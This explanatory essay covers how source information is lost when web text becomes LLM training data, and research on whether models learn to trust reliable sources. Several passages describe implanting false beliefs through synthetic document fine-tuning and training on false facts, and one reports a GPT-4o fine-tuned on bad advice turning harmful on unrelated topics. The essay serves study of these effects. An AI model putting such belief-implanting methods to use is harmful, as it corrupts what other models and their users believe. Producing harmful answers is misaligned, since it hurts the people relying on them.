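Content credentials are attached to a file, but a claim can pass through hundreds of files in different words. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes using language models to trace claims. The system would split a document into separate claims, follow each one's citations back to the original data and estimate any links the author left out. It would then score the sources at each step and look for circular citations. For example, a reader might discover that ten forum posts against spinach all go back to one leaflet.

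Forethought also proposes *reliability tracking*, which would give readers the track records that Goldman thought might be their best evidence about experts. A program would collect a public figure's past statements and check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against events, and promises against what the person did. Readers could see that someone is reliable on one topic but regularly promises too much on another. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, a cost that many readers could share. People would also have more reason to be honest if they expected others to look up their records.

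Forethought considers both systems more or less feasible with current technology, though a model's errors could accumulate over a long chain of citations. It expects people to be a bigger problem, because many readers may not care enough to use the tools, and unreliable speakers would have reason to attack the ratings, delete old statements or sue.

Another question is who decides what is true on disputed subjects. Forethought suggests letting users choose the sources they trust, or marking such claims as controversial. The first option could divide users in the same way as the simulated agents who trusted whoever agreed with them, because each side could score its opponents against the sources it trusts.

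Claims are hardest to trace when they come from a language model. A system can show the reader any documents it fetched, but it may have none to show for a claim the model learned in training. Forethought suggests treating answers without sources as weak evidence, which would give developers a reason to build systems whose answers people can trace.

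## What is left of a text's source after a model is trained on it?

When a language model repeats something it learned in training, it usually can't cite a document, because of how developers prepare the text. Most developers keep their methods secret, but a few publish every step. Suppose a hospital's website has a page called "Warfarin and your diet", which advises patients to eat about the same amount of spinach every week. The page has the hospital's logo, the name of the pharmacist who wrote it, the date of its last review and a link to a study. A patient could use all of these to judge the advice, but few of them would remain in the text used to train a model.

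### From web page to training text

The page would probably enter a training collection through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied public websites since 2008. It publishes the raw response from each website, extracted metadata and a plain-text version, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026). *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that most open collections start from these files and that their builders compete on how they filter them. At this stage the record still contains the page's address, the crawl date and the page's full code, including the logo and the link.

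Developers then extract the text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They found too many menus in Common Crawl's plain text, so they used a program called Trafilatura to extract the main text from the raw files. This removes the logo and the layout, and turns the link to the study into ordinary words. The pharmacist's name and the review date can survive only if the program treats them as main text. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a newer collection that records page metadata, lists FineWeb and three other well-known collections as not recording it.

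C4, an older collection, used a harsher extraction rule that kept only lines ending in punctuation such as a full stop. Freeburg (2026) notes in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that this removed the headings. It would have removed most bylines too. Extraction can also make different sources look alike. Freeburg points out that when a carefully typeset scientific paper and a brochure from a word processor are both PDFs, conversion programs give them the same format.

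FineWeb's developers then filtered the pages. They first checked each address against a list of adult websites, then removed pages that were repetitive, badly formatted or not in English. The address could count against a page, but they gave the hospital's page no preference for coming from a hospital.

Deduplication removes repeated text, and it often removes the evidence of who wrote something first. FineWeb's program calculates 112 codes from the five-word sequences in each document and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight codes match in at least one group. If the documents have a share *s* of their sequences in common, each code matches with probability *s*, so the chance of catching the pair is

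1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the program matches two pages is about 99% when their overlap is 0.85 and 77% when it is 0.75. The program then keeps one copy at random. If a forum member pasted most of the hospital's page into a post, FineWeb may contain the post and not the original. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes keeping the copy that Common Crawl had visited most recently instead, but that rule is no better at finding the original.

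Removing copies makes a model less likely to learn a claim from ten pasted posts as if ten people had reached it independently. But a loose paraphrase with an overlap of 0.5 has only about a 5% chance of being caught. The number of copies can also indicate quality. When Penedo and colleagues removed all the text in a 2013 snapshot that also appeared in later ones, the remaining tenth was of worse quality than the text they had removed. The Olmo 3 report calls the number of copies a weak sign of quality, which the model's developers knowingly gave up. The developers also deleted most repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more, partly to remove headers and footers, where websites often put their names.

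If the hospital's page survives all this, FineWeb stores its address and crawl date in fields separate from the text. Developers normally drop these fields when they prepare the text for the model. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe in *OLMo* how they prepared the text for an earlier model from the same institute. They put a marker at the end of each document, joined the documents, cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens and shuffled the chunks. The model received only the text and the markers.

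Cutting documents into chunks can also separate most of a text from its author's name. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) describes how, for Google's PaLM model, several short pages can end up in one chunk while a long document is spread over many. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the developers of another model, Gopher, first cropped each document from a random starting point. Freeburg calculates that *Moby-Dick* fills 35 chunks at 8,192 tokens each, the length used for Olmo 3, and at most one or two of these would include the title page.

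Finally, the model learns to predict each token, and it incurs the same penalty for mispredicting a hoax as for mispredicting the hospital's advice.

### Does training strip provenance?

Some critics conclude that a trained model retains nothing about its sources. The information architect Jessica Talisman makes a strong version of this claim in *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays*. She argues that language models strip provenance from knowledge "systematically, architecturally and by design", and calls a model's weights "a provenance-free zone". She compares training with the work of archivists, who hold that a record's value as evidence depends on knowing everyone who has kept it. The hadith critics applied a similar standard to reports.

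Talisman gives the example of a food scientist who publishes safe temperatures for home canning, citing government research and recorded cases of botulism. A model learns the temperatures and repeats them to a cook, who posts them on a forum without citations. The post then becomes training text for another model. The numbers may still be correct, but no one can tell from the post whether they allow for altitude or the size of the jar.

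A model's weights contain no list of documents that anyone can consult, but records of the training text may still exist elsewhere. Groeneveld and colleagues released enough files for researchers to reconstruct exactly which text was in every training batch, though a user talking to the model can't see that information.

Source information was often lost because nobody was trying to keep it, so "by design" seems less accurate. In Freeburg's account, developers mostly chose extraction tools for their speed, the amount of text they produced or their benchmark scores. For the DCLM collection, developers picked a program that was eight times faster than Trafilatura and gave equally good results.

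Talisman also says that a model has no mechanism for distinguishing a medical paper from the blog posts and Reddit threads in the same training data. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because a reader with no catalogue can still often recognise a medical paper. Several experiments suggest that a model can too.

### Judgments built into the mixture

Developers make some judgments about sources before training begins. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit's voters in effect chose the sources. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a program trained to recognise text like those pages, Wikipedia articles and books.

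Newer filters are more elaborate. Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller program to imitate the scores, and kept the FineWeb pages that this program scored at least 3. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A test model trained on the smaller collection scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on the same amount of text from the full FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

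Developers can also repeat the text they prefer. In an example from the Olmo 3 report, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of web pages on a topic and include the top 5% seven times. The table compares the text they had with the text they used in the first stage of training. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, they trained the model on the material more than once.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Ratio |
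|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |

These proportions are only loosely related to reliability. The developers set them by training many tiny models on different mixtures and estimating which mixture would do best on a set of benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks test medical knowledge, so a topic full of medical errors might get a smaller share. But the method adjusts whole topics and types of source, so it can't weight a good hospital's website differently from a bad hospital's.

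The scores for individual pages have a similar weakness. Olmo 3's quality filter was trained on examples of chatbot conversations and simple explanations, and FineWeb's educational filter was designed for grade-school and middle-school material so that it wouldn't favour very technical pages. A clear, friendly page that tells patients to avoid spinach could easily score higher than a dense pharmacology paper.

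The pharmacology textbook may not be in the training data at all. Freeburg reports that books made up about 15% of The Pile, a 2020 collection, but only 0.2% of the Allen Institute's 2024 collection, and the Olmo 3 collection has no separate source for them. Some textbooks may still be among the PDFs. If not, the model has to learn their contents from what their readers have written.

### Why it helps to guess the source

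After filtering and weighting, a text still contains a good deal of evidence about its source. Many pages still have bylines and references, and the Olmo 3 developers deliberately kept authors' names and employers in research papers, though they deleted web addresses from the PDFs. Vocabulary, spelling and tone also survive. A model can use this evidence to infer who is writing, which makes the next word easier to predict.

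Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of textbook and forum passages that begin "People taking warfarin should eat". The textbooks go on to recommend a steady amount of spinach 95% of the time and the forums 60% of the time, and the remaining passages say to eat none. A model that can't tell the two sources apart does best by giving the steady amount a probability of 0.775, for an average penalty of 0.53. A model that can tell them apart does best with 0.95 for textbooks and 0.60 for forums, which lowers the average penalty to 0.44. Training therefore pushes the weights towards recognising the source, as long as the earlier text contains some clue to it.

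Training teaches the model what each kind of writer says, but not that a textbook is right. The model could become very good at predicting what they say without favoring true claims over false ones.

Leaving out the web address may even lead a model to infer the source. Freeburg argues that a model that always sees chapter headings doesn't have to work out from the prose that a new chapter has begun. Similarly, a model that always saw the address might rely less on style. However, researchers who have put addresses back into training text report benefits.

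### Models of authors

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas developed this idea into a general account of language models in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). He argues that a model sometimes infers the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote a text, and that these inferences then influence what it predicts. In one example, a version of GPT-3 is given a prompt in which a character called Pat is about to watch someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. If the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. If the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration before, the model writes that Pat expects the ball to land first, then explains why this is wrong.

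Andreas tested whether a model could learn about authors from articles with no author labels. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements from a single author, and trained a small neural network on them.

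The trained network had nevertheless learned to separate the types. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, and 89% of its output was type A. The internal state therefore affected the output as well as reflecting the input.

But Andreas's authors differed in what they believed, which is easier to detect than a difference in style. Neither type A nor type B was closer to the truth, so the network could not learn whom to trust. The experiment shows only that ordinary prediction can teach a network to tell authors apart.

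Andreas also describes an experiment on real text by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. They found a single unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. It is easier to tell from a review whether somebody likes a product than whether they know anything about it, so this experiment too doesn't show that a model can judge reliability.

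*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Nitish Joshi and colleagues, proposes the *persona hypothesis*, which holds that a model groups writers who have features in common and that some of these groups are more truthful than others. Encyclopedia editors and scientists might form one of the more truthful groups, because both write formally and usually check their facts. The model could then treat a claim in that style as likely to be true, even on a subject where its training data included little of the group's work.

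Joshi and colleagues could predict, from a model's internal state before it answered a question, whether the answer would be true. They also found that fine-tuning a model on true answers about some topics made it more truthful about others. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could have other explanations. For example, a model might have learned that certain questions attract wrong answers without connecting those answers to any kind of writer.

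Later work at OpenAI supports part of the idea. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give bad advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance, and found that it began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They traced much of this to an internal pattern that was most active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern increased the harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. This suggests that models group speakers and carry a group's behaviour over to new subjects. But the group in this study is people who mean harm, and a patient also needs to recognise the forum member who means well but is mistaken.

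### Telling authors apart by style

Style can be distinctive enough to identify one person. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on the work of each of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, after removing publishers' information, prefaces and chapter headings. They then measured how well each model predicted a book by each author that it hadn't been trained on. In all ten repetitions, each model predicted its own author's book better than the others' books, and the researchers could match every book to its author by choosing the model that predicted it best.

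They used the same method on the fifteenth *Oz* book, which originally appeared under L. Frank Baum's name. The model trained on Ruth Plumly Thompson's books predicted it better than the model trained on Baum's, which agrees with the modern view that Thompson wrote it.

Part of an author's style is in words that readers barely notice. When Stropkay and colleagues replaced all content words, such as nouns and verbs, with a placeholder, leaving only words like "the" and "of", the models still learned reliable patterns for five of the eight authors. They learned them for six authors from the content words alone, and for three from the parts of speech alone.

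This is good evidence that knowing the author helps prediction, and therefore that ordinary training rewards learning about style. It doesn't show that a general chatbot could name the author of an unsigned page. Stropkay and colleagues compared whole novels by only eight possible authors, whereas a forum post may be two sentences long and could be by almost anyone.

Accuracy on the harder task depends heavily on how much text there is and how many people might have written it, so no single figure covers it. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, report that language models did worse as the number of candidates grew, partly because they could read only a limited amount of text at once. Current models can read far more, so that limit probably matters less now. Huang and colleagues also warn that short texts are unreliable evidence, that people's style changes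 with the subject and over time, and that co-authors can hide one another's habits.

The patient, however, only needs to know whether the writer is more like a pharmacist or more like somebody repeating family advice. A model could learn that distinction from the writing of thousands of pharmacists without being able to identify any of them. Even a style cue that is right only 90% of the time makes up for most of the accuracy a reader loses without a label.

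### What models have learned about news outlets

A model can also learn an outlet's reputation, because people write about newspapers by name. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested this in models that read images as well as text. They took six dull news articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a railway, and made screenshots of them under the names of eight British and American outlets. For each screenshot, they asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no".

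In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of "yes" ranged from about 550 to 1 for *The New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*, even though the articles were the same. The model ranked the outlets in nearly the same order as Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news organisations, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical order). With only eight outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1, and the researchers had deliberately picked outlets with very good or very bad reputations. The model also favoured "yes" for the *Daily Mail*, which the website rates poorly.

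Less famous outlets are probably harder for models to judge. Liao and Cao describe an earlier study by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer (2025), in which language models rated news sources from their names alone. The models' ratings agreed only moderately with human experts' ratings, and whether a model gave a rating at all depended on the source's popularity.

Among the seven models that Liao and Cao tested, larger ones generally separated the outlets more sharply and ranked them more as people do. But two models of about the same size, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen, differed almost fivefold in how far apart they placed the best and worst outlets. Liao and Cao attribute this to the models' training data, which would make sense if the models had learned the outlets' reputations from text.

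They also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named sources and public records and the other using anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet affected the main model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. The model still rated a badly sourced article credible under a trusted outlet's name, and a well-sourced one not credible under a distrusted outlet's name.

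Liao and Cao see this as a failure to use the evidence in the article. But their question was about the news *source*, and one weak article is little reason to call *The New York Times* untrustworthy. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. A fairer test would be to ask the model whether a particular claim in the article was true.

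A reporter's name made almost no difference in the main model, perhaps because few reporters are famous enough to have a reputation in the training data. However, appeals to authority within an article also had little effect. The model seems to have responded to one institutional cue, the publisher, and only slightly to other signs of expertise.

Liao and Cao also found an internal pattern that affected these ratings. Adjusting it changed the model's answers about the original eight outlets and seven others, including NPR and InfoWars. The model therefore used its estimate of an outlet's credibility, rather than merely containing one that the researchers could detect.

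None of this shows that the model learned more from *The New York Times* than from the *National Enquirer*. Extraction would have removed the *Times* logo from many of its articles, and the model could have learned from other pages that the paper is respected. Someone who had never read either newspaper could rank them the same way.

### Similar verdicts for different reasons

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, doubts that models judge sources the way people do. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), he describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The models often gave ratings similar to people's, but people's explanations referred to outside facts, past events and their own experience,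 while the models' explanations relied on patterns in the language.

He concludes that a model can distinguish a reliable claim from an unreliable one only "by analogy to prior linguistic patterns". This is partly because a model trained on text can at best have read that a newspaper got a local story wrong, while a person may have seen the mistake firsthand. But most people also know most newspapers' reputations only from what others have said.

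The explanations are weaker evidence than the verdicts. A model's written reasons may not describe how it arrived at its answer, and people's explanations of their own judgments can be unreliable too. Liao and Cao avoided this problem by changing the model's internal state and seeing its answers change. Quattrociocchi's point matters most when a source's language no longer indicates how reliable it is. If a respected newspaper got a new owner and began inventing stories, for example, its style might stay the same for years. Readers who had checked some of the stories would notice before a model that knew only the paper's style and past reputation.

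### What style can't show

Careful forgery also makes style weaker evidence of a text's source. Somebody selling a useless supplement can copy a hospital's tone, way of writing doses and habit of citing studies. The more accurately they copy these, the closer the style's likelihood ratio gets to 1. Huang and colleagues point out that people can use language models to imitate another writer or disguise their own style, so a good imitation no longer takes much skill. A reader with the web address could see that the page didn't come from the hospital, but a model trained on the text without the address could not.

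Style also can't show whether anyone checked the text. If three pharmacologists review a chapter on warfarin and find no mistakes, its wording stays the same, although readers now have better grounds for believing it. A retracted paper also reads as it did before the retraction. A model can learn that text in a certain style has usually been reviewed, but it can't tell from the style which papers were not.

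Developers sometimes remove the style as well. For a later stage of Olmo 3's training, its developers took discussions from academically relevant parts of Reddit and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them as multiple-choice questions with answers. These questions made up 5.9 billion of the roughly 100 billion tokens in that stage, and training on them made models slightly better on knowledge tests. But if someone's guess about spinach had been among those discussions, the rewriting would have removed the spelling mistakes and the words "my cousin is a nurse", and the model would have learned the guess as the answer to an exam question.

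## Do models learn more from sources that have proved reliable?

A model can distinguish a pharmacology paper from a forum post and still learn equally from both. To test whether it learns more from the more reliable source, researchers need sources whose track records they control and whose style doesn't reveal their reliability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random six-character strings as the sources.

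### A reliable tag and an unreliable one

The researchers started with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and a database of 4,000 famous people. For each person they wrote six questions, about gender, dates of birth and death, region, nationality and occupation. They replaced most of the names with aliases, which were random strings. Some of the training documents were definitions, each with a tag, an alias and a name, such as a tag followed by "xyz" and "Cleopatra". Others were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so a definition could help the model predict an answer only if the model connected the two.

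In the first stage of fine-tuning, one tag stood for a reliable source and another for an unreliable one, and each introduced 1,000 aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, so if one paired xyz with Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did; one might pair an alias with Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

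In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, 320 for each tag, and no questions. The researchers then asked it about these aliases and marked an answer correct if it was true of the person in the definition, regardless of the tag. The scores therefore measured how far the model had *internalised* each definition, or treated it as true when answering later questions.

The model did better on aliases that had come with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. It is meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, and implicit because nobody designed the training to have this effect. The second stage had no questions, so the model couldn't lower its penalty by treating the tags differently. It also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, much as Hovland and Weiss's students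 remembered the articles they distrusted.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant", and report them only in graphs averaged over 20 runs, not as numbers. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of these questions right. The model had also absorbed some false information in the first stage, since it did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition.

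The gap depended on how well the tag predicted the truth. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model internalised the reliable source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones. It did this even though the training questions contradicted those false definitions. People can similarly believe a newspaper's false report because the paper is usually right.

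The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion weights. This may be partly because a model can't detect that a definition is false unless it has already learned something about Socrates. The effect also generally appeared only when the person's name came last, probably for the same reason that Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model couldn't reverse facts about celebrities.

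The effect also weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of documents the model processes before each change to its weights. It almost disappeared when one batch contained nearly all the data, but the model also lost much of its accuracy on everything else. It isn't obvious what this means for pretraining, where batches are very large but each is a tiny fraction of the text.

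### How ordinary training might produce this

One possible explanation is *gradient alignment*. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the penalty on some text fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If D is a definition and Q is a question about the same alias, a small training step of size η on D changes the penalty on Q by about

−η × (gradient for D · gradient for Q)

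The dot stands for a product that is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, in which case training on the definition also improves the answer. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without answering the question better.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients for the new aliases after the first stage, before the model had trained on their definitions. The gradients for definitions and questions were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. This nearly restates the result, since a definition that improves an answer must push the weights in a helpful direction, and it does not explain why the first stage produced this alignment. The researchers suggest that training in small batches favours weights for which different documents have similar gradients, and that this similarity does less harm when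 a definition matches its answers. The results for batch size fit this idea, but the general loss of accuracy makes them hard to interpret.

Another possibility is *selective retrieval*. The model might store definitions from the two sources in slightly different parts of its weights. During the first stage, it would learn that only one of these parts helps answer the questions, and it would keep retrieving from that part when asked about new aliases.

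The researchers tested this with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. While the model processed a question about an alias, they used the probe to try to identify which tag had introduced that alias. The probe failed when the definitions had the standard order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model therefore probably doesn't identify an alias's source and then use the definition only if that source is reliable. It might still retrieve information only from where it stored the reliable definitions, and so find nothing useful about the other aliases.

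If so, the tag affected what the model learned without leaving a label it could use later. This would protect the model from the sleeper effect, but it would also make the model's distrust harder to undo if the source turned out to be right.

A less mechanical interpretation is that the tags came to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly describes the model as inferring a source's reliability from training text that the source's claims would explain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation useful but don't think it would have led anyone to predict the result, because nothing in training rewarded the model for applying those meanings to new aliases.

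The researchers also gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the names, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag, which is hard to fit into any of these accounts. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable source, but that doesn't explain why it did better with the new tag than with one that had always been reliable. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. So the model clearly learned less from a source with a bad record than from one with a good record, but it is less clear that it learns more from a source with a good record than from one with no record.

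Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect with questions about films and books as well as famous people, in language models other than Pythia, and in a network that reads images. They also found a weak version in a small model they trained from scratch on a number puzzle. When they gave this model more questions about each alias, it learned the answers without the definitions, and the definitions stopped making any difference. A source's record may therefore matter most for facts a model can't easily learn elsewhere.

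All of these datasets are artificial, which the researchers list as a limitation. Real websites don't carry a six-character tag that always predicts whether they are right. "Reliable" here also means only that a source agrees with other training text. The researchers warn that sources repeating a widespread conspiracy theory could look reliable because many other documents would agree with them.

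### When training texts disagree

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested sources that contradicted each other. The researchers fine-tuned the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched one of the two accounts. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

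When the unlabelled descriptions always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's account of the remaining chatbots 98% of the time. That share was 100% when TechNews was right in 90% of cases, 92% when it was right in 75%, and 60% when neither outlet was more reliable.

These effects are large, but the model only had to repeat one of two descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also ran early tests in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable outlet described, but the results were inconclusive.

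A model that repeats a claim may not use it in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When the researchers compared the true and false capitals directly, the models favoured the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a separate game, a fixed program tried to pick the capital from eight cards using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. It picked the false capital 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. These figures are low partly because the program could correct for one wrong answer. Even so, a test of recall alone may greatly exaggerate how much a model has learned from a source.

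Berglund's outlets had no reputation before the experiment. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models already have preferences from pretraining. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, including different birthplaces, universities and employers. They wrote five biographies from each set, using a different style for each set, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on all of them. They then used short statements to test which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour each style half the time.

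| Favoured style | Other style | How often the model chose the favoured style's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The newspaper biographies still did better than the novelistic ones when the researchers wrote the test statements in a novel's style, so the model wasn't just favouring text that resembled the test. Two Chinese models showed similar preferences in Chinese. Larger versions of Pythia preferred newspapers to social media more strongly, and one with 6.9 billion weights preferred newspapers 77.3% of the time.

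These preferences are sensible but weak. Novelists don't offer their stories as fact, yet the model accepted the novelistic version more than a third of the time. It also treated that version much like a social media post, although people do use social media to make sincere claims.

Li and colleagues think models come to prefer a style because other documents tend to agree with texts written in it. To test this, they added the names of invented newspapers to the start of biographies. The newspapers formed two groups that contradicted each other, and some people also had neutral biographies that supported one of the groups. The model showed almost no preference when the groups had equal support. When nine out of ten neutral biographies supported one group, the model favoured that group's claims about people who had no neutral biographies.

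Preferences from pretraining were also easy to change. The model stopped favouring newspapers when novels and newspapers had equal support in the new training data, and it favoured novels when most of the supporting text agreed with the novels.

This plausibly explains how a model could come to prefer textbooks without anyone telling it which books are good. But agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when sources copy one another. A model that counted the ten copied forum posts about spinach as independent support could learn to distrust the textbook on other questions too.

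### False documents with respectable names

The results so far suggest that a false claim should be easier to implant if it seems to come from a respected source. Slocum and colleagues tested this in their study of implanted beliefs and found little sign of such an effect.

Their method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, starts with a detailed description of a world in which the chosen claim is true. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the description includes background information, supporting arguments and likely consequences. Another language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It then generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them. The 40,000 documents average about 500 tokens each, so roughly 20 million tokens all support one claim.

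When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more alike without changing their number, the model answered direct questions just as well but used the claim less in its wider reasoning. This may help explain why Tian and Rizoiu's models, which saw many similar statements about capitals, rarely used the false facts.

To test whether credibility affected belief, Slocum and colleagues had a model edit the finished documents. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with real, well-known ones, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of authority. None of these edits clearly changed how strongly Llama 3.3 70B believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the change in tone may not have been the cause. Belief depended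 much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly.

The researchers then added a short warning to the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. These warnings reduced belief in egregious claims, such as a different law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model still learned from such documents even though it easily recognised that they were false when the researchers showed it one and asked whether it was trustworthy.

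Only one change completely prevented the model from believing the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations that began by listing the claims and telling it to pretend they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. A warning without the instruction to pretend didn't work in conversations either, except for egregious claims. The instruction also worked less well in ordinary documents than in conversations.

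Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Another possible explanation is that the model could predict the rest of the conversation by copying the false claims from the instruction, so training may have changed its weights less. But copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false claims and the model still believed them.

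### Why the results differ

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Implicit meta-learning was stronger in larger models, so Llama 3.3 70B should have been more sensitive to sources than Pythia 2.8B.

A better explanation is that Krasheninnikov's model could use the tags in the first stage to tell which definitions would help it predict the answers, while nothing in Slocum's documents showed that claims from a famous university were more useful than claims from an invented one. Slocum's model could have relied on what it had learned about the university in pretraining, but a good reputation in other people's writing may not affect learning in the same way as a record of useful claims. Li's results complicate this explanation, because the model preferred newspapers before the new data gave it any reason to. That preference was for a whole style of writing. Slocum and colleagues changed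 the style only when they removed the technical language, which was also the only edit to the sources that seemed to matter.

The position of the source may matter too, because a name that appears after a claim can't affect how the model predicts the claim. When Li and colleagues moved the newspapers' names to the end of the biographies, the model stopped grouping the newspapers that agreed. Krasheninnikov's tags always came first, while Slocum's institutions could appear anywhere in a document. But position doesn't explain why warnings at the top had so little effect.

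Competition between conflicting documents may make the effect of a source larger, but it can't be necessary, because Krasheninnikov's second stage had no conflicting definitions and the tags still made a difference. Competition may matter because a model with only one account to learn can lower its penalty by learning it, whoever wrote it. Slocum's fine-tuning data contained thousands of documents for the claim and no organised case against it, while Berglund's and Li's models had to choose between conflicting documents.

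The number of documents probably explains more. If a model gave each document from a poor source a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and treated 100 such documents as independent, together they would multiply the odds of the claim by nearly 14,000. With 40,000 documents that all agree, the model would end up convinced whether its sources were good or poor, so even a strong preference for good sources could be undetectable. Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so that would be a better range to test for an effect of credibility.

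The large number of documents does less to explain the results with warnings. A document known to be a fabrication should have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so even 40,000 of them would leave the odds unchanged. The model seems not to have used the warnings this way while learning. One of Krasheninnikov's smaller experiments skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "isn't", so the model had only the words' ordinary meaning to go on. It learned more names from the "is" definitions, but it did no better on questions about those people's lives. These results suggest that understanding a label may have only a limited effect on learning unless the model has also seen that the label predicts something.

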